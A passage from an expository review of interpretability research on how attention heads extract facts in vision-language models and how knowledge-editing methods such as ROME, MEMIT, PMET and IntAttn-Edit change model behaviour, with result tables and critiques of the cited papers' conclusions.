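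The extraction step seems less affected. Nikankin and colleagues identified the components that each model uses for text and for images, then swapped the two sets at particular positions. Swapping them had little effect at the question's tokens, where only 12% of the components overlapped, or at the last token, where 38% did. Swapping the components that process the image or the corresponding text reduced performance to the level of random components. Different heads and neurons can therefore do similar work at the last token, provided the earlier positions supply suitable vectors.

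Studies of individual heads also fit the order found in text. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that the question's meaning reaches the final tokens first. Heads in the middle and later layers then bring in information from the image, which need not pass through the question's words. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) separates the sources of certain heads' outputs and finds that the target image's tokens supply most of the information that identifies it. Those heads help find the right image among several, so they may not be the ones that extract facts.

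### Writing the name down first

If the problem is that the entity's name is missing from the early layers, a model could solve it by writing the name before it answers, because the name would then pass through every layer as ordinary text. Venhoff and colleagues tested this with chain-of-thought prompts that asked each model to describe the image, identify the entity and then derive the answer. The text models also had to reason before answering.

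| Model | From text, direct | From text, with reasoning | From image, direct | From image, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 35% | 19% | 18% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41% | 46% | 23% | 28% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 45% | 28% | 37% |
| Pixtral-12B | 41% | 45% | 36% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 35% | 28% | 43% |

Reasoning closed the gap in Pixtral-12B and halved it in LLaVA-1.5-13B. LLaVA-1.5-7B was the only one of the 14 models that did not improve on images, which Venhoff and colleagues attribute to its less structured responses. LLaVA-MORE-8B gained 5 points on images, but so did its text model, so the gap stayed at 18 points. If LLaVA-MORE-8B wrote the correct name, late recognition alone would not explain the remaining gap. The model may have failed to follow the instructions, or its training on images may have damaged its recall from text.

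A name seems to help with other visual tasks too. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that models match familiar, nameable things between images much better than unfamiliar ones, even when the models' vectors contain enough detail to match both kinds.

Many newer models write out their reasoning by default. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined four of them, with 9 to 30 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B. On 1,257 questions about pictured entities, 76% of the errors involved mistaking the entity for a different one. Given the name instead of the image, the models answered 85% of those questions correctly. Recognition is therefore the larger problem for these models. This does not contradict the earlier results, because Venhoff's and Cohen's teams excluded unrecognised entities and tested models that mostly answered immediately.

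Recognising the entity does not guarantee the answer. *GraphSeer* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B on 500 questions from each of two collections. The model could name the pictured entity for 35% and 47% of the questions, but it answered 6% and 11% correctly from the photograph. When the question included the name, it answered 8% and 14% correctly. The image made recall somewhat worse, but the model failed on most questions even when it had the name.

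## What do the heads do after a fact has been edited in the MLP layers?

Knowledge editing changes a chosen fact in a trained model without retraining the whole model. People use it to correct outdated or wrong facts. Researchers also use it to test theories of recall, typically by inserting a false fact, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in New York. The best-known methods change only MLP weights, although others edit the attention matrices. An MLP edit changes the answer at the last token but leaves the heads' weights the same, so researchers can use it to see how the same heads behave when the subject's vector is different.

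### How ROME and MEMIT insert an attribute

ROME, a method by Meng and colleagues, changes the output matrix W_out of one MLP layer. It represents the subject by a key k, the layer's activations just before W_out at the subject's last token, averaged over different preceding texts. Gradient descent then finds a vector v that makes the model predict the new attribute if the layer outputs v at that token. The edited matrix is

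W_out + u (v − k W_out)

where u is a column vector with k u = 1, so the key k now produces exactly v. ROME chooses u so that the layer's output for other keys changes as little as possible. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, spreads the change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once.

The search for v runs through all the later layers, including their attention heads, and can return any vector that produces the new answer. The edit changes the subject's vector, so a head that reads that vector may write more of the new attribute at the same attention weight, attend more strongly to the subject, or both.

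### Attention carries the new attribute

Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, measured which components support the new attribute in GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B. With h as the last token's vector and c as the output that a component adds to it, a component's contribution to a word y is

log P(y | h + c) − log P(y | h)

They subtracted the same quantity in the unedited model. In successful edits, attention in the middle and late layers supplied most of the increase for the new attribute. MLP layers added little in GPT-2 XL and somewhat more in Llama-2-7B.

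The pattern was similar for ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and in-context editing, which states the new fact in the prompt and changes no weights. Strong support from attention is therefore not limited to MLP edits. Only attention can carry a fact from an earlier position to the last token, whether the prompt states the fact or an edit writes it at the subject's position.

Cao and colleagues also report that attention and MLP layers in the middle of the network jointly suppress the old attribute. Part of this apparent suppression may come from using log-probabilities. Suppose the old attribute has a logit of 5, the new one has a logit of 0, and there are no other words. Raising the new logit to 8 cuts the old attribute's probability from 99% to 5%, even though the old logit is still 5.

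*Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows how an edit changed the output of a single GPT-2 head. The prompt was about a kind of controller, and ROME had inserted "Intel" as the answer. Before the edit, head 3 in layer 15 attended to "controller" and wrote "controller", but after the edit it wrote "Intel". Yao and colleagues suggest that edits may leave the stored fact unchanged and "merely add signals" to the circuit that reads it.

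### One mask for many edits

In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that ROME and MEMIT work by causing "overattention", in which later layers attend too strongly to the edited signal and so fail to retrieve an old fact that is still stored.

Their main tool is a mask, a grid of ones and zeros the same size as the edited matrix. Multiplying the two entry by entry sets some of the edited weights to zero and keeps the rest. For ROME, they trained one mask on 3,000 separate edits, each with its own edited matrix, while keeping the model's weights fixed. The training objective favored making the old attribute more probable than the new one, removing few weights, and keeping the model's output close to that of the unedited model. For MEMIT, they made 1,000 edits at once and masked only one of the edited layers.

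They then applied each mask to edits that it had not been trained on:

| Method and model | Weights removed from the layer | Old attribute more probable than new | Top word matches the unedited model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama-3.2-3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama-3.2-3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
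| MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

The ROME masks also worked on ten relations that were absent from training, reversing 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama-3.2-3B. A fixed mask can't contain the old answers to facts it wasn't trained on, so the rest of the model must supply them. The result also suggests that different edits depend on many of the same weights. Only 18% of the weights that the masks removed had received large updates from ROME.

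To find out what the mask undoes, Holmov and colleagues split the answer's logit into contributions from each layer. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer contributed 4.55 after a ROME edit, compared with 0.13 for the original fact in the unedited model, and attention's contributions rose sharply in the layers that followed. In Llama-3.2-3B, the edited layer's contribution grew only modestly, but attention contributed much more in layers 19 to 21. The mask removed these increases in attention's contributions. In Llama, it also removed a burst of MLP contributions just after them, so attention's output probably caused that burst.

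Apart from this, the MLP layers after the edit made broadly similar contributions for old and new facts. Holmov's team concludes that these layers continue to process the old fact much as before. But the contributions would also be similar if the layers processed the new attribute the way they had processed the old one.

In a final test, the team kept the mask active while ROME searched for its edit, and the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. This is good evidence that most edits need the masked weights. It is weaker evidence that the edits need excessive attention, because the mask acts on an MLP matrix and would equally block a strong signal that the heads read in the usual way.

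### Does the model attend too strongly to the subject?

An attention head can contribute more without giving the subject a larger attention weight. Suppose a head gives the subject a weight of 0.5 both before and after an edit. If the amount of the new attribute it would write at a weight of 1 rises from 0 to 6, its contribution rises from 0 to 3. Holmov's team measured such contributions, so their results alone can't show that the heads attend more strongly.

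Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, measured attention weights to explain why an edit damages other facts. The table gives the share of prompts for which GPT-J assigned a higher probability to the true attribute than to the inserted one. The last column shows the results when they limited the attention weight on the subject during editing.

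| Example, after moving the Eiffel Tower to New York | Unedited | ROME | ROME with limited attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the Louvre? | 82% | 80% | 81% |
| The same, after a sentence stating the new fact | 62% | 30% | 49% |
| What colour is the Eiffel Tower? | 80% | 12% | 28% |

The edit does little harm unless the edited subject appears in the prompt. When it does, the model often gives "New York" the higher probability, even if the question is about a colour.

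In both kinds of damaged prompt, the inserted attribute was more probable when some heads had greatly increased their attention to the subject's last token. Wang and colleagues took the largest such increase in each layer and added these up over the layers they examined. The total correlated with the inserted attribute's probability at 0.55 in one test and 0.53 in the other. To test for causation, they ran the edited model with attention weights from the unedited model in ten consecutive layers. When they replaced the weights in the middle and upper layers, the inserted attribute's probability fell by 54% in one test and 90% in the other. Excessive attention to edited subjects therefore causes much of the damage to other facts.

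The results count against the overattention account on whether an edit needs this attention to succeed. The method in the last column adds a penalty to the search for v when any head attends to the subject more strongly than every head in its layer did before the edit. With the penalty, GPT-J still preferred the new attribute on 99.8% of the edited prompts, compared with 99.9% without it. On paraphrases, the figure fell from 99.6% to 96.4%. Llama-3-8B gave almost the same results. Most ROME edits can thus succeed with attention much closer to normal. The test isn't conclusive, because the penalty allows some increase in attention and the search may compensate by finding a v from which the heads write more of the new attribute. A more direct test would impose the unedited model's attention weights on the edited fact's own prompt.

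The penalty recovered only part of the lost accuracy. On questions about other attributes of the edited subject, Llama-3-8B scored 93% before editing, 29% after ROME and 48% with the penalty. Some of the remaining loss could come from heads that attend to the subject regardless of the question, like the subject heads in Pythia-2.8B. Once the vector at "Eiffel Tower" strongly favours "New York", these heads would write "New York" even when the question is about colour, without attending to the subject any more than before.

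### When the old answer returns

An edited model can also return to the old attribute when other text comes before the question. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) call this superficial editing in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and two Qwen2.5 models with added text related to the old answer. In the Llama model, the old answer was again the top prediction in 29% to 73% of cases, depending on the editing method and the kind of text. These rates don't apply to edits in general, because Xie's team selected facts for which at least one editing method had already shown the problem. Cao's team did not select facts this way, and found that ROME-edited GPT-2 XL kept the new answer on 36% of prompts that cast doubt on it and on 7% of prompts that cast stronger doubt.

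To find where the reversal happens, Xie and colleagues copied vectors from a run with the added text into a run without it. At the subject's last token, copying vectors from early layers made the new attribute less probable, but it still ranked above the old one. The added text therefore seems to weaken the new fact there without restoring the old one. At the prompt's last token, copying vectors from later layers made the old attribute more probable than the new one. Logit lens results suggest that this reversal comes from attention in a few late layers.

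They then silenced every head whose own output, read with the logit lens, gave the old attribute a probability above 10%. Average probabilities in the full models changed as follows:

| Model and editing method | Old attribute | New attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, ROME | 57% → 36% | 16% → 21% |
| Llama-3-8B, MEMIT | 57% → 37% | 16% → 18% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ROME | 58% → 37% | 12% → 18% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT | 58% → 32% | 12% → 26% |
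| Qwen2.5-14B, ROME | 56% → 40% | 14% → 21% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MEMIT | 55% → 37% | 14% → 22% |

The old attribute lost 16 to 25 percentage points and the new one gained 3 to 14. These heads help bring back the old answer, but it remained more probable than the new one on average in every row, so other components must contribute too.

To study what these heads write, Xie's team used a singular value decomposition again, this time of W_O alone. It expresses each head's output as a sum over fixed writing directions, where only the coefficients depend on the prompt. The team set each coefficient to zero in turn and ranked the directions by how much this lowered the old attribute's probability under the logit lens. They kept the top 5% or 10%, about 6 or 13 of a head's 128 directions.

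In six heads of the Llama model after ROME edits, the top 5% of directions together put the old attribute among the five highest-ranked words in 6% to 64% of cases, depending on the head. They did the same for the new attribute in at most about 6% of cases. This contrast is partly due to the method, which chose the directions for their support of the old attribute. Removing the directions from the running models is a better test. Removing the top 5% lowered the old attribute's probability by 5 to 9 percentage points and raised the new one's by 3 to 5. Removing the top 10% lowered the old attribute's probability by 8 to 13 points and raised the new one's by 5 to 8.

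The team reports a similar pattern in Llama-3.2-3B models trained to forget certain facts. When added text brought back the forgotten answer, removing the top 5% of directions lowered the answer's probability from 54% to 35%.

Xie and colleagues conclude that these directions encode the old knowledge, but a narrower interpretation seems safer. The experiments identify heads and directions that produce the old answer, which is weak evidence that the edited model still stores the old fact. A direction that raises the logit of "Paris" can be used for every fact whose answer is Paris, so it need not store anything about the Eiffel Tower. The added text also mentions the old answer, and the heads may copy it from there instead of extracting it from the subject.

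### A suppressed fact or a stronger signal?

Methods that recover the old answer without mentioning it give better evidence that the fact survives. Holmov's mask is one such method. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) found another that leaves the edited weights unchanged. They trained a single input to place before every prompt and tested it on facts left out of training. Across three models and five editing methods, it restored the unedited model's top prediction for 80% of those facts, a relative improvement of about 10% over the mask. The same approach raised factual recall in unedited models by a relative 54%, so it may strengthen recall in general as well as counteract the edit.

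The old fact's survival is not very surprising, because ROME changes only one of GPT-2 XL's 48 MLP layers, and whatever the other layers contribute to the old fact is still in their weights. Even in the edited layer, ROME adds its change to the old matrix. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) tries to restore the old answer using only the edited model. The information an edit adds is concentrated in the strongest singular directions of the edited matrix, and deleting those directions moves the output back towards the original.

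That removes all the edits at once. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) shrink only selected entries of those directions to reverse some edits and keep others. In one test on GPT-2 XL with ROME, agreement with the edited model on the edits they wanted to keep was 74%, against 21% when they deleted the directions entirely.

Recovery alone doesn't show why the edited model normally gives the new answer. The edit may suppress extraction, so that heads that would have retrieved the old attribute attend to the edited signal instead. Or it may write a very strong signal, which the heads read normally and which outweighs the old attribute at the last token. The second explanation fits more of the evidence. Edits still succeed when researchers limit how much the heads attend to the subject, and attention plays a similar part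 when the new fact is stated in the prompt. The signal is also unusually strong. GPT-2 XL gave the original attributes an average probability of 4.5% before editing, but gave the inserted ones 87% after ROME. In the same model, the layers that MEMIT had edited contributed more to the old attribute's logit than before, although suppression would be expected to lower it. Excessive attention probably adds to the effect, most clearly when a prompt mentions the edited subject but asks about something else.

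Holmov and colleagues argue that suppression also explains why edits fail to carry over to related facts. In many cases, a simpler explanation is that the prompt does not name the edited subject, so the edited layer may never receive the key that triggers the new output. For example, Cao's team changed who a person's sibling was, then asked questions that identified the person only indirectly, such as by a company they had founded. After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL answered none of these questions correctly, and Llama-2-7B got 4% right.

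When the prompt does contain the name, the model can give the new attribute instead of answering the question. Yao's team edited a model to change the home country of the designer Thierry Mugler from France to China, then asked for the official currency of his home country. The edited model answered "China", and a head that had extracted the currency before the edit now extracted "China" too.

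## Can a fact be changed at the attention heads instead?

Cao et al. and Holmov et al. found that after an MLP edit, much of the support for the new attribute comes from attention, even though the heads' weights stay the same. Editing the heads themselves might therefore work too. If a country head turns the Colosseum's vector into "Italy", changing the head's OV circuit might make it write "France" instead.

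The main objection to editing a fact at an attention head is that one head handles many subjects. In Pythia-2.8B, a single head promotes the right country for the Colosseum, the Taj Mahal and Roger Federer. If it does so by translating a component that all Italian things share into "Italy", then changing that translation to put the Colosseum in France would put the Pantheon there too. To change only the Colosseum, the edit has to depend on something that distinguishes it from other Italian things, and the head may not read much of that information.

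ROME's formula shows the difficulty. For the attention output matrix, it gives

W_O + u (v − k W_O)

where the key k holds the values that the layer's heads have gathered for the Colosseum, v is the desired output, and k u = 1. For another subject with key k′, the output changes by (k′ u)(v − k W_O), so k′ u should be close to 0. Suppose a key has only two entries, one for being Italian and one for being the Colosseum. If the Colosseum's key is (3, 1) and the Pantheon's is (3, 0), a vector u with entries 0 and 1 changes the first and spares the second. But if the heads pick up the second entry only faintly, so that the Colosseum's key is (3, 0.1), u needs the entries 0 and 10. Any other subject with 0.5 in the second entry then gets five times the change intended for the Colosseum. MLP layers leave more room for such distinctions. In GPT-J, a key for W_out has four times as many entries as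 a key for W_O.

### Attention matrices against MLP matrices

Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, made an early comparison using MEND, a method that trains small networks to convert an ordinary fine-tuning gradient into a weight change. The training favours changes that produce the requested output, including for variants of the input, and that leave unrelated outputs as they were. In the main experiments, MEND edited the MLP matrices of a few layers. The researchers then repeated the largest experiments on the query, key, value and output matrices of the same layers. Success is the average accuracy on the edited input and its variants:

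| Model | Attention matrices edited | MLP matrices edited |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, 2.7B | 73% | 81% |
| GPT-J, 6B | 54% | 88% |
| T5-XL, 2.8B | 63% | 88% |
| T5-XXL, 11B | 78% | 89% |

MLP edits did better than attention edits in every model and did less harm in the two GPT-type models. In GPT-J, perplexity on unrelated text (a measure of how poorly the model predicts that text) rose by 0.031 after MLP edits and by 0.122 after attention edits.

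Only the results for T5, a family of models with a separate encoder, concern facts. Those models had to answer questions about entities. The GPT models instead had to learn to continue a Wikipedia passage with ten tokens that a smaller model had generated. Mitchell's team also edited only the last three layers of the GPT models, which leaves out many of the heads that extract attributes.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that MLP edits may work better simply because MLP layers hold most of the parameters. They did not test this by editing equal numbers of weights. Parameter count can't explain why the gap is 34 points in GPT-J and only 8 in GPT-Neo, because both models have about twice as many MLP weights as attention weights in each layer.

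### Optimising both outputs, editing one matrix

Later methods build on MEMIT, which searches for a change to the layer's whole vector at the subject's last token and then makes the MLP matrices produce that change. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *PMET*, object that the vector also contains the attention output and everything from earlier layers, so the MLP matrices have to learn content that isn't theirs. They first tried searching for a new MLP output alone, but the search sometimes failed to reach the new attribute. PMET therefore adds a free vector to each output and optimises the two together:

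x^l = x^(l−1) + (a^l + δ_a) + (m^l + δ_m)

It then discards δ_a and edits the MLP matrices so that they produce m^l + δ_m. This is odd, because the search found δ_m with the help of δ_a, which the edited model never receives. The edits still succeed more than 99% of the time.

Li's team left the attention weights unchanged because of a measurement on 1,209 facts in GPT-J. They compared the last token's vector with the output of each attention and MLP layer. After layer 15, the MLP outputs settled in a stable direction, while the attention outputs kept changing. They concluded that attention keeps extracting different kinds of knowledge and mostly encodes general patterns for doing so, which should not need to change for a new fact. This inference is weak because a changing output does not show what the weights store. They also measured at the prompt's last token, whereas PMET edits at the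 subject's last token.

Their ablation is better evidence. When they updated W_O as well as the MLP matrices, success on the edited prompts changed by at most 0.1 points. Success on rephrasings rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points, depending on the number of edits, but accuracy on facts about other subjects fell by 1.2 to 3.4 points. That drop is small, but it is the kind of spread to other facts we would expect if the objection were right.

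The evidence for including δ_a in the search is mixed. Without it, success on rephrasings was half a point higher after 1,000 and 5,623 edits, but 3.8 points lower after 10,000. PMET also divides each change among the layers differently from MEMIT, and this matters more. With MEMIT's division, PMET's success on rephrasings after 10,000 edits dropped from 92.8% to 78.4%, below MEMIT's 88.6%.

### Editing both in proportion to their effect

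*Balancing Knowledge Updates* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite view, that editing only MLP layers leaves outdated knowledge in attention. In causal tracing on Qwen2.5-7B, restoring attention outputs had the strongest effect at the subject's tokens in about the first five layers. This agrees with the earlier finding that early attention helps build the subject's vector in Qwen models.

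Their method, IntAttn-Edit, treats W_O as a memory in the same way that MEMIT treats W_out. The key is the combined content that the heads have gathered, just before W_O, and the value is the attention output. Let the rows of K₁ and V₁ be the keys and desired values of the new facts, and let K₀ be a large sample of keys whose outputs should stay the same. The method chooses the change Δ that minimises

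‖K₁(W_O + Δ) − V₁‖² + ‖K₀Δ‖²

which gives

Δ = (K₀ᵀK₀ + K₁ᵀK₁)⁻¹ K₁ᵀ (V₁ − K₁W_O)

The first term of the sum asks for the new facts, and the second penalises changes to everything else. IntAttn-Edit computes a corresponding change for the MLP matrices and scales the two by a balance factor α:

α = attention's causal effect / (attention's causal effect + MLP layers' causal effect)

new W_O = W_O + α Δ_attention

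new W_out = W_out + (1 − α) Δ_MLP

To calculate the causal effect, the researchers restored a layer's output, measured the share of the lost logit gap between the right answer and a wrong one that this recovered, and added up the shares over the layers. They set α to 0.3 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.1 for Mistral-7B. They edited attention in layers 2 to 4 of Qwen and 3 to 6 of Mistral, and MLP matrices in layers 4 to 8 of both models.

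The table gives the success rate on ZsRE, a collection of factual questions, compared with MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which both edit only MLP layers:

| Model | Edits at once | IntAttn-Edit | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100 | 92.7% | 91.7% | 85.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 300 | 87.8% | 84.3% | 73.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 500 | 86.2% | 83.6% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 97.0% | 95.4% | 96.9% |
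| Qwen2.5-7B | 300 | 94.0% | 91.4% | 95.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 500 | 92.1% | 91.1% | 86.9% |

IntAttn-Edit beats MEMIT by 1 to 3.5 points, and by nearly 6 in Mistral on a second dataset. AlphaEdit did better with 300 edits in Qwen, despite the paper's claim that IntAttn-Edit has the best success on ZsRE at every batch size. IntAttn-Edit also preserved unrelated answers slightly better than MEMIT, whereas PMET's attention update made preservation worse. One possible reason is that IntAttn-Edit shrinks the MLP change when it adds the attention change, while the PMET ablation added an attention change on top of a full MLP change.

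On ZsRE, the gains are no larger in Qwen than in Mistral, although α is three times as high in Qwen. If the gains came from updating knowledge stored in attention, they should be larger where α is larger. The method also edits early attention, which helps prepare the subject's vector, rather than the later heads that extract the attribute. It is therefore closer to an MLP edit at the subject than to a change in how heads read out a fact.

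An ablation in *Commonsense Knowledge Editing Based on Free-Text in LLMs* (2024) separates the two contributions more clearly. The task is to change everyday knowledge such as what someone about to get married wants, where the answer averages 16 tokens. For each item, the method selects three layers whose outputs differ most from their inputs and edits both attention and MLP matrices. GPT-4 then scores how closely the output matches the target. The last column covers related prompts that test whether the change carries over:

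| Matrices edited in GPT-J | Score on the edited item | Score on related prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and MLP | 60.3 | 41.7 |
| MLP only | 58.5 | 40.1 |
| Attention only | 18.8 | 9.3 |
| None | 14.5 | 7.2 |

The paper's figures don't support its conclusion that attention is "crucial". Adding attention to an MLP edit gains 1.8 points on the edited item and 1.6 on related prompts (misprinted in the paper as 0.6). Attention edits alone improve on the unedited model by only 4.3 points, compared with 44 for MLP edits alone.

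### Editing where the relation is

When the relation comes after the subject in a prompt, an edit at the last token of "Lionel Messi" affects the model's answers about both his language and his club. *Relation Also Knows*, by Liu and colleagues, reports that after ROME changed Messi's native language to Chinese in GPT-2 XL, the model also named Shanghai Shenhua as his club.

Their alternative, RETS, still edits an MLP matrix, but it takes the key from the last token of the prompt, in a middle-to-late layer (layer 36 of 48 in GPT-2 XL). The last token has information about both the relation and the subject by that layer, so the new output can depend on both. With RETS, the same model kept FC Barcelona as Messi's club. Over the whole test, GPT-2 XL still ranked the true attribute above the inserted one on 78.5% of other questions about the edited subject, compared with 41.1% after ROME. For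 Llama-2-7B, the figures were 83.1% with RETS and 53.6% with ROME.

Editing at the last token creates the reverse problem. Prompts with the same relation but different subjects have similar keys there, so an edit meant for Messi may change the languages the model gives for other people. RETS therefore collects keys from such prompts and requires the edited matrix to give nearly the same outputs for them as before. Without this constraint, accuracy on other subjects in GPT-2 XL fell from 68.6% to 35.1%. Even with it, RETS did worse than ROME on other subjects and much worse on rephrasings. The last token's vector may still depend on how the prompt words the relation, which would explain the loss on rephrasings. RETS also lowered the fluency scores of longer texts, while ROME hardly changed them.

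### Adjusting attention while the model runs

Because the model computes attention weights anew for each prompt, a researcher can adjust them without editing the model's parameters. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, did this on prompts that contradict a stored fact, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". Before any adjustment, GPT-2 small repeated the false attribute in 96% of 10,000 such prompts, although it had stored the true one.

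Two heads, head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11, provided about 70% of attention's total support for the true attribute over the false one. They did this by attending to "Google" and lowering its logit, not by extracting "Apple" from "iPhone". Disabling both reduced the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.

Ortu's team then multiplied these heads' attention weights from the last token to the false attribute by five, and the error rate fell from 96% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads lowered the error rate from 70% to 50%. The team stresses that the first change alters only two values in a model with 117 million parameters, but the comparison is misleading because those values are activations, not parameters.

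The intervention cannot insert a new fact because it only weakens a competing answer. The correct answer has to be in the model already, and whoever applies the intervention has to know which word in the prompt is false. The intervention may also be fragile. Ortu and colleagues note that another team found it hard to increase factual answers by scaling attention weights, and they think narrower prompts or a less targeted change may explain this.

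Cao and colleagues insert new facts without changing the model's weights. Their method, MEGA, collects vectors from prompts that elicit the old answer and prompts that elicit the new one, then fits a map from the first group to the second. When the model runs, MEGA applies this map to the residual stream just after attention writes to it, in many middle and late layers. A detector switches the map on only for prompts that seem to concern the edited fact.

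On prompts that cast doubt on the new fact, GPT-2 XL kept the new answer in 100% of cases with MEGA, far more often than with ROME. Attention probably has little to do with this, because SAKE, an earlier method with the same detector, reached 99% while changing only the final layer's vector. MEGA changes the whole residual stream, so its results also can't show that attention's own contribution is the best thing to change.

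### Comparing the sites

Researchers scored these methods on different prompts and by different rules, so only rows from the same source are comparable. The last column shows how well the model preserved facts about other subjects.

| Source and model | Where the change is made | New fact | Rephrasings | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, GPT-J, 10,000 edits | MLP | 99.5% | 92.8% | 71.4% |
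| Same | MLP and attention | 99.5% | 93.5% | 68.6% |
| Liu and colleagues, GPT-2 XL, single edits | MLP, at the subject (ROME) | 100% | 96.4% | 76.0% |
| Same | MLP, at the relation (RETS) | 100% | 71.5% | 68.6% |
| Cao and colleagues, GPT-2 XL, single edits | MLP, at the subject (ROME) | 100% | 80% | 86% |
| Same | Residual stream after attention (MEGA) | 99% | 93% | 87% |

Edits at these sites succeed about equally often on the edited prompt, but they differ in how far the change spreads. Editing at the subject carries over well to rephrasings but damages other facts about that subject. Editing at the relation protects those facts, though the change carries over less well to rephrasings.

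MEGA's lead in the table depends on which facts are edited. On a second collection, about well-known entities, it inserted only 80% of the new facts in GPT-2 XL, compared with 96% for ROME. In Llama-2-7B, it preserved 33% of the edited subject's other facts, compared with 53% for ROME. Each of these tests used only 120 edits.

Editing attention matrices alone did clearly worse than editing MLP matrices in both direct comparisons. Neither comparison targeted the heads that extract a particular relation, such as the ones that link countries to their capitals in Pythia-12B. Editing only those heads would test more directly whether a fact can be changed there.

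### Why a successful edit does not locate the fact

Where an edit works is poor evidence of where the model stores a fact, so these results don't show that facts are in the MLP layers. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used causal tracing to measure each MLP layer's importance for each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They then edited the facts with ROME at nine layers. On average, the edits achieved more than 96% of the possible increase in the new attribute's probability at every layer but the last. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. An edit can succeed by adding a strong signal anywhere on the way to the output, without changing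 the stored fact. Hase and colleagues tested only MLP layers, but the same reasoning applies to attention. IntAttn-Edit's gains therefore don't show that early attention stores facts. Attention-only edits could also fail even if heads do store facts, because the heads' matrices may lack the capacity to change one subject without changing others.
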